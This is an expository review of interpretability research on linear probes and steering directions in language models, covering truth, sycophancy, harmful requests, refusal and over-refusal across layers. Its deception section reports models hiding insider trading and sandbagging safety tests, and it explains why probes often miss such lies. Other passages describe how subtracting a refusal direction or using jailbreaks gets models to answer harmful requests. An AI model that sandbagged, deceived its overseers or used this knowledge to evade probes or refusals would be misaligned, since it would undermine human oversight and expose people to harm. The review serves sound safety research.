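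Other studies had found that post-training makes models more sycophantic, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may explain why. Their comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. Post-training alters much else in a model, and the shift in directions could be a by-product of the new behavior. Even before post-training, truth probes detected sycophancy only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.95 or more for a probe trained on sycophancy.

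### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues then tested whether the directions influence answers. They steered the 8-billion-parameter Llama at layer 15 while it processed 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they compared the log probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one domain increased the difference by 0.05 on average, which raises the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction reduced the difference by 0.07, which lowers those odds by about 7%.

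Both effects are small, and the interventions mostly changed the model's confidence without changing which answer it favored. The test also suits directions drawn from factual datasets, as many of the specific ones were, because all the questions were factual. The general direction had to cover sycophancy too, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced the difference even more than the general one. A fairer test of these two directions would be whether steering makes the model less likely to give in to a mistaken expert.

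As Ying and colleagues note, one possible explanation is that the general direction is a sum of specific ones and the model uses only the specific ones. The sum could then be used to monitor the model but would be a poor way to change its behavior.

### Strategic deception

A monitor would be most valuable for lies that serve a goal, such as a model hiding an illegal trade from its managers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes on such lies in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025). They gave a model the same simple fact after instructing it to be honest and after instructing it to be deceptive, and trained a logistic regression probe to tell the two cases apart. Because the fact's wording is identical in both, the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on concealed insider trading and on deliberate underperformance in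 safety tests ("sandbagging"), although the training data contained no examples of either.

Later tests of the method were less favorable. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and tested them on ten datasets of deception. With the original pair of instructions, AUROC averaged 0.689, ranging from 0.984 on a game in which the model is prompted to lie to 0.374 on questions where an assigned role puts the model under pressure to deny facts it has learned. On sandbagging it was 0.518. Probes trained directly on each dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a hyperplane other than the one the instructions produced could separate nearly every dataset almost perfectly.

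The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. The best single pair of instructions raised mean AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset, from a list that targeted particular types of deception, raised it to 0.797. That figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the pairs after seeing the results.

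One example suggests why AUROC could fall below 0.5. A prompt cast the model as a spokesperson for Boeing, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about a software fault before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify an honest answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the result for expectation-inverted lying, where the prompt also asked for the opposite of what was true.

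Kinds of lies can differ just as sharply within one collection. Liars' Bench, released in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open-weight models produced. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other examples of honest and deceptive text and tested them on four Liars' Bench datasets. The table shows the probes' AUROC two-thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model.

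| Kind of lie | Logistic regression | Quadratic probe | Linear probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity in a game | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous subject | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column also had the advantage of using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response had been deceptive. Even so, the shape of the boundary does not seem to be the main obstacle to transfer. The quadratic probe, which can fit curved boundaries, did no better overall than logistic regression.

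The last row shows how wording can make a probe appear to fail or succeed. In the corresponding data for Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, whereas most honest responses claimed knowledge. Checking only whether a response contained a denial gave an AUROC of 0.916. High scores on such data mean little, because 2.5% of random directions had an AUROC of 0.926 or more.

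Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared lies and honest responses that used the same words, "I do not know the answer." They derived their main deception directions by having the model play honest and deceptive characters. One of these directions had transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset in three of four models, with a mean AUROC of 0.916 in Llama. On the identical sentences, it scored 0.721, within the range of random directions, which scored up to 0.733.

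Another direction did better, with an AUROC of 0.793 on Llama's identical denials. To compute it, the researchers put the same denial after questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, then took the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The direction's AUROC also exceeded the random range in Mistral and, narrowly, in Qwen, but not in Gemma, for which they had only 34 lies. Because the questions before the identical denials differed, the direction may partly reflect what the questions were about.

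## Harmful requests and refusals

Post-training teaches chat assistants to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In most data, the harmful requests are therefore also the refused ones, and a probe that separates them from the rest could be detecting either harmfulness or refusal. This matters when the probe is a safeguard, because if a clever prompt gets the model to answer a harmful request, a probe for harmfulness should still flag the request but a probe for refusal will not.

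### The refusal direction

Interest in the boundary between harmful and harmless requests grew after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed a "refusal direction" as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. When they added this direction to the model's activations on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday tasks, the model began to refuse them. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This study and several later ones also ran the opposite causal test, weakening refusal, and models then answered harmful requests that they had previously refused.

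These experiments show that one direction is enough to change whether a model refuses, but not whether other directions would do the same. They also don't establish what the tested direction represents, because the researchers computed it from harmful requests, which the model mostly refused, and harmless requests, which it mostly answered.

### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses and harmful requests that it wrongly answers. They compared the activation at the last token of the request with the activation at the last token of the whole prompt. These positions differ because chat models use a template that adds a few tokens between the user's last word and the reply. Attention gives both positions access to the entire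 request.

At each position, they formed one cluster from refused harmful requests and another from answered harmless ones, then checked which cluster was nearer to the mistaken cases, meaning harmful requests the model answered and harmless ones it refused. At the end of the request, the mistaken cases lay nearer the cluster that matched the request's harmfulness, but at the end of the prompt they lay nearer the cluster that matched what the model did.

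Suppose, for example, that the first entry of a model's activations records harmfulness and the second records the coming refusal. Suppose also that harmfulness is three times as strong as refusal at the end of the request, while refusal is three times as strong at the end of the prompt. A difference in means fitted to the ordinary cases then points along (3, 1) at the end of the request and (1, 3) at the end of the prompt.

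| Request | End of request | Score with (3, 1) | End of prompt | Score with (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | (3, 1) | 10 | (1, 3) | 10 |
| Harmless, answered | (−3, −1) | −10 | (−1, −3) | −10 |
| Harmless, refused | (−3, 1) | −8 | (−1, 3) | 8 |
| Harmful, answered | (3, −1) | 8 | (1, −3) | −8 |

The two probes agree on every ordinary case and disagree on every mistaken one, although both positions contain both concepts. The clusters therefore show which concept dominates at each position, and the other may still be present more weakly. The overlap seems to be small in Llama 2, where the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, according to conference slides by Zhao and colleagues, compared with 0.6 in the imaginary model.

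The same method suggests how some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) work. For some types, activations still lay on the harmful side at the end of the request but had moved away from refusal by the end of the prompt, so the model apparently represented the request as harmful but answered it anyway.

### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Steering with either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates cannot show that the two directions have different functions. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a task in which recognizing harm and sounding like a refusal would lead to different answers. They followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. When the request is for a cake recipe, the steered model should answer "Certainly"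 if steering makes it classify the request as harmful, and "No" if steering only makes it more likely to refuse.

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The first row alone would be weak evidence about the refusal direction, since the answer was already "No" and the direction may have had no effect. The second row is more informative because adding the direction changed the answer to "No". If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made the model more confident that a bomb could cause harm.

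In an online discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it, so the refusal direction may only promote words that often appear in refusals. The researchers largely agreed. They described the direction's name as functional, and said that without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly", steered models gave a mixture of real refusals and answers resembling "No". The experiment thus separates harmfulness from a tendency to produce refusing words. It remains unclear whether models also have a more abstract concept of declining.

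Further evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal comes from models that no longer refuse. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that linear probes separated harmful from harmless requests in twelve small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters), with a mean AUROC of 0.982. Other people had altered four of these models to stop refusing, and AUROC in those four was within 0.003 of the figure for the ordinary chat versions. A probe that depended on refusal should have done much worse on the altered models. *HARC* (2026) later found the same separation and fine-tuned models to couple the two directions more tightly.

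Zhao and colleagues also turned the harmfulness clusters into a detector, Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to detect harmful content. Llama Guard 3 did better on Llorente-Saguer's plainly worded requests. With the cut-off set so that 1% of harmless requests were flagged, it caught 93% of the harmful ones and Latent Guard caught 58%, though their AUROCs were close, at 0.994 and 0.959. Latent Guard was applied to much smaller models in that test, which may explain part of the gap.

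### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. They may lack a necessary ability, or the user may have left out the document they want summarized. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. They used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

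In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between the directions for two categories was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. Sampling error cannot explain these low cosines, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to each other than to those for inability or missing information.

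A cosine of 0.5 between two refusal directions is weaker evidence of a common direction than it seems, because ten of the eleven directions start from the same pool of harmless prompts. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless prompts were all equally far apart. They would form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from the harmless average to the other two would meet at 60 degrees, which is a cosine of 0.5. Two categories can therefore have this cosine even when they are no closer to each other than either is to the harmless prompts.

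Steering gives better evidence that the categories have something in common. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on 100 requests that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each set. The table gives the percentage of each set that the model refused after steering, with the set it should refuse listed first.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
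|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Humanizing requests | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Steering along almost every direction made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had little effect in Llama and practically none in Qwen. The other eleven directions look alike partly because they all push refusal close to 100%, which would hide any differences in their strength. With much weaker steering, Llama refused 46% to 60% of the requests it should refuse, depending on the direction, and 30% to 34% of harmless ones.

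The directions differed more in the wording of the refusals they produced. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for humanizing requests, all 25 refusals they classified cited the model's limitations. With the direction for professional advice, all 25 cited safety or ethics. The difference was less clear in Llama, where safety was the most common reason with both directions.

Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. For each category, they listed the 1,000 dictionary entries that best distinguished refused from answered prompts. Between 878 and 893 entries, depending on the layer, appeared on all eleven lists. They interpret these as a shared core of refusal and the remaining entries as the source of its style. The shared pool of harmless prompts is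 a problem here too, because any entry that is unusually inactive on those prompts will tend to appear on every list.

### Refusal cones

A difference in means gives one direction per dataset. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until steering with it controlled refusal while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible. They applied this method to Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Their directions were more effective than the difference in means at making models refuse harmless instructions.

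They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given N unit vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to each other, a *refusal cone* contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

and every vector in it must control refusal. The λs cannot be negative because a vector that encourages refusal would then come with an opposite that discourages it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions, and concluded that refusal does not depend on a single direction.

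Cones are compatible with a flat boundary, however, and even with a model that uses only one direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two activation entries exceeds a cut-off, so the one direction it uses is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or any positive combination of them raises the sum. These vectors form a two-dimensional cone around (1, 1). The cones found in real models meet stricter conditions, including the limit on side effects, so this example may not fully explain them.

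Two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other, because later layers may turn a change along one into a change along the other. In a second search, Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that remain unaffected when researchers intervene on the others. They found several that each controlled refusal, which is stronger evidence that refusal has more than one independent cause inside these models.

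### Refusing harmless requests

*Over-refusal* is the refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the model often represents such a request as harmless and refuses it anyway. This would suggest that over-refusal uses the ordinary refusal direction.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" The direction from answered to over-refused requests only partly matched the direction for refusals of harmful requests, with a cosine of at most about 0.4, and it varied with the task. Over-refused translation and sentiment requests each lay close to other requests for the same task instead of forming a cluster of their own.

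Maskey and colleagues also report that it takes more principal components to account for 80% of the variation among over-refused requests than among refused harmful ones, and they take this as a sign that over-refusal has more dimensions. But the count reflects all the ways the requests differ, such as whether they ask for a translation or a decryption, so it doesn't measure the number of refusal directions.

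Joad and colleagues' data allow a more direct test of whether refusal is the same for harmful and harmless requests. If Gemma 2 9B added one fixed refusal vector to its activations in both cases, the difference in activations between refused and answered harmful requests would point the same way as the corresponding difference for harmless requests. The cosine between the two differences was only 0.28, while repeated estimates of each difference had cosines of 0.86 and 0.77. Gemma therefore doesn't seem to add a single fixed vector, although the topics of refused and answered requests probably differ as well, which would also lower the cosine.

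A linear probe separated over-refused requests from refused harmful ones almost perfectly, even at Llama's first layer. Maskey and colleagues warn against reading much into this result. The two sets came from different datasets and used different words, and at the first layer a model has done little more than look up the tokens.

### Many directions and one boundary

These findings of multiple directions do not refute linear separability, because two separable sets have infinitely many separating hyperplanes. Suppose a hyperplane with normal vector w gives every activation a score at least m away from zero, and no activation is longer than R. Adding any vector shorter than m/R to w changes each score by less than m, so every activation stays on the same side and the new w still separates the sets. In 4,096 dimensions, w can be changed in 4,096 independent directions.

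The separating directions can also be far apart, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular probes that classified every case the same way. Llorente-Saguer compared two harmfulness directions in four small chat models. One came from the largest value of each activation entry across the tokens of a prompt, and the other from the last token, as in Arditi and colleagues' work. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart on average (a cosine of about 0.3), but when Llorente-Saguer tested each on the activations used to fit the other, mean AUROC was 0.983 and 0.940. A cosine this low therefore does not show that either direction fails to separate the requests, or that the requests need two boundaries.

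Better evidence against separability would be a carefully fitted linear probe that does badly on held-out cases while a non-linear probe does well. Joad and colleagues' categories could produce this result if the direction from answered to refused requests in one category were opposite to that in another. But most of the cosines they report between these directions are well above zero.

### What two-dimensional plots can show

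*Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* (Hildebrandt et al., 2025) makes a different argument against linearity, based on plots of activations. It uses principal component analysis as well as t-SNE and UMAP, two methods that reduce thousands of dimensions to two by keeping each point near its closest neighbours. It concludes that refusal is non-linear and varies with the model and layer.

Neither t-SNE nor UMAP preserves straight lines or large distances, so their plots provide little evidence about whether a flat boundary separates refused requests from answered ones. A boundary that looks curved in a plot may be flat in the model's activation space, and several separate clusters of refused requests could all lie on the same side of one hyperplane.

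Clean separation in such a plot does not prove that a flat boundary exists, either. If activations formed four tight clusters in the XOR pattern described earlier, both methods would probably draw four islands, each of a single colour. Such islands show that neighbouring activations tend to share a label, so a curved boundary could probably separate the labels.

Principal component plots are more informative because each axis is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so if a straight line separates two groups in the plot, a hyperplane separates them in the full space. Groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable along a direction it leaves out.

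### Probes that read the wording

A harmfulness probe can score almost perfectly without detecting harm. Every harmful instruction in AdvBench, a widely used test set, ends with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless ones in Alpaca do. Llorente-Saguer found that the final punctuation mark alone separated the two datasets with an AUROC above 0.99, and removed that punctuation before fitting any probes.

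Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear probes on seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters to separate one set of harmful prompts from one set of harmless ones. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but between 0% and 43% on harmful prompts from two other datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets, so the probes could have achieved most of their accuracy there from wording alone.

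To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to remove the harm but keep the structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts labelled only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. The content was harmless both times, so most of the difference must have come from the phrasing. Vocabulary also mattered, as the probes wrongly labelled 40% to 80% of safe questions with alarming words, such as "kill", as harmful.

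The phrasing of the prompts may also explain how accuracy could fall to zero. One of the training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, whereas the harmless training prompts from Alpaca are mostly instructions. A probe could separate them by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. It would then misclassify AdvBench, which consists of harmful instructions. Llorente-Saguer, whose harmful and harmless training prompts were both instructions, got much better transfer, with a mean AUROC of 0.961 for HarmBench against Alpaca.

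The two studies also used different measures. Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed cut-off, which can collapse even when a probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well. But a poor cut-off cannot be the whole problem. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 flagged about 10% of the prompts in a new harmless dataset and none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. The flagged harmless prompts therefore scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so no cut-off could have separated the two sets.

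### Harmfulness during training

A probe that relies on wording should work even on a model that has learned nothing. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama, Pace and colleagues tested this on 39 snapshots of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. For each snapshot, the researchers computed directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, hate speech and violations of privacy. AUROC was already very high near the start of training.

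A language model then rewrote the test prompts in different words. For several kinds of harm, AUROC in the early snapshots fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. For violence and privacy, AUROC stayed close to 1 even in the untrained model, so some other cue must have survived the rewriting.

The most informative test used the prompts of Wang and colleagues, which pair harmful requests with harmless ones of the same structure. AUROC on these prompts was near 0.5 in the untrained model and rose during training. The trained model therefore distinguishes harmful from harmless content, and the direction captures some of that difference. This is compatible with the poor results Wang and colleagues found on similar prompts. A probe may score "How to make a bread" below "How to make a bomb" but still classify both as harmful, because both scores are above its cut-off due to the shared phrasing.

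Steering distinguished the early directions from the later ones more clearly than AUROC did. Steering the finished chat model with directions from the earliest snapshots produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect, even when those directions ranked the original test prompts well. Directions from later in training made the model refuse more often. The seven directions never merged into one, and privacy remained the most distinct. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that harmfulness directions vary with the type of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. However, some of the pattern among the seven directions was already visible before training, so part of it must come from the wording of the prompts.

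### Better training data and a better question

When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of the models that Wang and colleagues studied classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly, on the same datasets where probes had failed. This may be because a model assesses the harmfulness of a request more fully when it has to answer a question about it than when it is only about to respond to the request.

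In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, added a short instruction to classify the user's message and then read the activation. They used 13 datasets of jailbreaks, hidden malicious instructions and ordinary chat, and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. The instruction raised mean AUROC by about 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.03 in Gemma 4 12B and less than 0.01 in Qwen 3.5 9B, where it was already near its ceiling. On HarmBench, AUROC in Llama rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Even the score of 0.81 without the instruction suggests that probes transfer much better after training on many datasets than after training on a single pair.

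Asking the models to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". Naming the real classes gave a further improvement only at a strict cut-off that flags few harmless messages. An unrelated sentence about the ocean improved results slightly for Gemma but not for Llama. David and Fomin conclude that asking a model to classify makes its activations easier to separate across datasets, but they do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

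## How separability changes with layer, token position and model size

A probe that works well at one layer can fail at another. To find out where a concept is separable, researchers run a *layer sweep*. They pass each text through the model once, save the activation at every layer, fit a separate probe for each layer, and plot the held-out scores against depth. Because each text needs only one pass, a sweep takes little more compute than probing a single layer.

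### What the peak of a sweep means

The layer where a probe scores highest is not necessarily the one that computes the concept. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a probe at layer 20 can read anything an earlier layer wrote, unless a layer in between cancelled it. The score also depends on how much unrelated variation lies in the same direction.

Suppose an imaginary model writes a concept at layer 10 and never changes it, so the average scores of the two groups differ by 2 from then on. At layer 10, unrelated information in the same direction has a standard deviation of 2. By layer 15 the model has subtracted most of it, and by layer 30 it has added new information there. If the scores are Gaussian, the earlier formula for AUROC gives these values:

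| Layer | Gap between mean scores | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 15 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| 30 | 2 | 2.06 | 0.75 |

Across the layer sweep, probe accuracy peaks five layers after the model writes the concept into its activations. The model still represents the concept at layer 30, although a probe decodes it less accurately there.

Probe accuracy can also peak far from the layers where the concept affects the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to. Probes read expertise best at layer 8, but changing the activations there did not affect the output. The same change began to influence the output only around layer 36, where probes found little signal. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations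 for the objects influenced the model's answer, although probes read the count poorly from them. In the last layer, probes read the count well from the same positions, but the activations there no longer influenced the answer.

Small differences between layers are weak evidence. Bouwens, in *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, used 215 prompts to train probes on four chat models to recognize 16 categories of task. Some categories, such as spatial navigation, became readable at earlier layers than others, but the exact order depended on how Bouwens rescaled the activations before fitting the probes. The order from standardized activations had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the order from raw activations, and 0.10 with the order from activations scaled to equal length. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late layers.

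How separability changes with layer also depends on how fine a distinction the probe has to make. *Distinguishing concreteness differences in LLM representations* used human ratings of how concrete or abstract words are. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes, probes separated the most concrete words from the most abstract ones in shallow layers, but did less well on smaller differences in concreteness.

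### Facts early, calculations late

Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of judging a statement true or false. They used nine sets of statements, three of them from Marks and Tegmark, and tested every layer of four chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

| Task | Example of a true statement | Where truth becomes separable |
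|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers, almost perfectly |
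| Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late layers, AUROC about 0.8 |
| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston | Late layers, imperfectly |
| One-step arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers, clearly |
| Two-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers, less clearly |
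| Three-step arithmetic | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers, least clearly |

Each set had 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. False results in the arithmetic sets differed from the correct ones by at most 10, so that their size would not reveal that they were false. Poulis and colleagues fitted logistic regression probes to the last-token activations for 70% of each set and tested them on the rest.

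The order fits the tasks, since a model can look up where Paris is in a few layers but has to calculate 37 + 15 before it can compare the result with 52. At layer 12, AUROC for one-step arithmetic was still only about 0.65.

Counting over two cities gave results similar to those of the factual tasks, probably because the model can check each city separately without counting. AUROC fell when Poulis and colleagues lengthened the list to three cities, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from counting than from the length of the list.

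Truth also accounted for much less of the variation in the harder sets. At layer 25, the probe's direction captured 17% of the variance in activations for single facts and 29% for pairs of facts, but only about 1% for one-step arithmetic and for counting over five cities. The one-step arithmetic probe still scored well on held-out statements, so a direction can separate true from false statements even when it captures little of the variance.

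Poulis and colleagues conclude that task difficulty limits truth directions, because their probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe fitted to counts over two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five, compared with 0.82 for a probe fitted to five-city counts. A probe fitted to two-step arithmetic stayed below 0.65 on three-step arithmetic.

On the hardest tasks, the model may fail to compute the answer. If it hasn't worked out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) by the last token, its activations there contain no correct verdict for a probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare their probes with the models' own answers, and they acknowledge that the models might represent truth non-linearly or spread it over several tokens. A low probe score on three-step arithmetic is therefore evidence against a readable verdict at the last token, but not against a linear representation in a model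 that can do the sum.

### From association to truth

An almost perfect score in an early layer can also be misleading. The probe for single facts was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. It ranked them correctly only from the middle layers onwards.

The two-dimensional account of negation explains the reversal, because a probe trained on affirmative statements reverses negated ones when the polarity-sensitive direction is stronger than the general truth direction. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained:

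| Layer | General truth direction | Polarity-sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.1 | About 0.38 |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 |
| 16 and later | Larger | Smaller and declining |

If each share is proportional to the square of its direction's strength, the polarity-sensitive direction is about twice as strong as the general one at layer 7, as in the earlier example about Paris.

Bürger and colleagues had found the two directions at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the pair as a stage in the model's processing rather than its final representation of truth. They describe what probes detect in the early layers as a surface feature, but it must involve more than the wording, because matching Paris with France takes knowledge, or at least a learned association. The effect of the "not" is missing in those layers.

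This also casts some doubt on comparisons that use only one layer per model. Bao and colleagues counted how many topics each Llama model passed on a negation test. For each model, they chose the layer where the averages for true and false statements were far apart relative to the spread within each group. That ratio can be high in a layer where a probe still reverses negated statements, and Poulis and colleagues found that the ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks. Some models that failed the negation test might therefore pass it at a deeper layer.

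The probe direction also changes with depth. For the first four tasks in the table of nine, probes from early layers had different directions, but after a sharp change in the middle layers, the directions became much more alike. They stabilized less for arithmetic and the longer counts.

### Asking the model to judge

The truth direction for the same statements can change if the prompt asks whether they are correct. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then read the activation at the final colon. For simple facts, the new directions were almost at right angles to those from plain statements, but differently worded instructions gave very similar directions.

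The angle alone would be weak evidence of a real difference, but probes trained on plain statements also did much worse on the instructed versions of the counting tasks. For single and negated facts, their scores dropped sharply at certain layers. Scores for arithmetic probes dropped less.

Instructions also helped probes transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks without an instruction and 1.0 with one. The two-step probe transferred weakly without an instruction but reached 0.96 with one. None of the instructions made probes transfer well to the harder counting tasks. In the two Gemma models, instructions mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts.

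In one control, replacing the question with a nonsense sentence but keeping "Answer:" changed the directions less and did not improve transfer. In another, keeping the question but leaving out "Answer:" gave nearly the same directions as plain statements. The effect therefore seems to require both a question about correctness and a sign that the answer comes next. This may be because the probe partly detects the answer the model is about to give.

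### Middle layers and the last layer

In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues studied 11 models on six scientific topics. They found that separability increased in deeper layers. It also increased when the prompt called for structured reasoning or for behavior in line with safety training, even if the rest of the text stayed the same.

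A probe's accuracy can rise with depth because the probe is detecting the format of the prompt rather than an abstract concept. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes sorted prompts into deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means inferring the best explanation). Accuracy was near chance in early layers and reached 100% at layer 32, four-fifths of the way through the model. Differences in format between the three sets of prompts fully explained the probes' accuracy, and the model did not reason differently on them. Saglam and colleagues' prompts also differed in their instructions, so a probe could have responded to those.

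Most other studies find that scores peak earlier. In several studies listed in Lee and colleagues' survey, probes for sentiment and political perspective do best in the middle layers and then decline, while probes for time and place stop improving about halfway through. For six concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness, both probing and steering worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. *Where meaning lives* (2026) found that the last layer was rarely the best place to read features of word meaning, but warned that a lower score there doesn't mean the information is gone.

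The two patterns are partly compatible, because separability can increase in deeper layers without peaking in the last one, and because the pattern can differ between concepts. When a model continues a text about chemistry, information about the topic remains useful until the next word is chosen. The truth of a sentence that has just ended is much less useful for that choice. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* reports that grammar and meaning were both encoded at least partly linearly in DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model than most in this literature, but that the strength of each encoding varied differently across layers.

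The middle-layer peak is still puzzling because the mathematical arguments for linear concepts apply only to the last layer. They rely on the model's final step, which scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the activation's values, and earlier layers do not feed directly into that step. Yet in experiments, concepts separate most clearly and steering works best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues note that most reported cases of non-linear arrangements come from the last layer.

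Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) offer a partial explanation in *Layer by Layer*. They used the activations from each layer of several models for 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. They attribute this to compression, which they measure by how evenly the activations spread over different directions. The activations have an effective dimension of 4 if four directions account for equal shares of the spread, but only about 1.2 if one direction accounts for 97% and the other three for 1% each. In models that predict the next token, the effective dimension dips in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues suggest that these layers have discarded noise but kept the information the tasks need.

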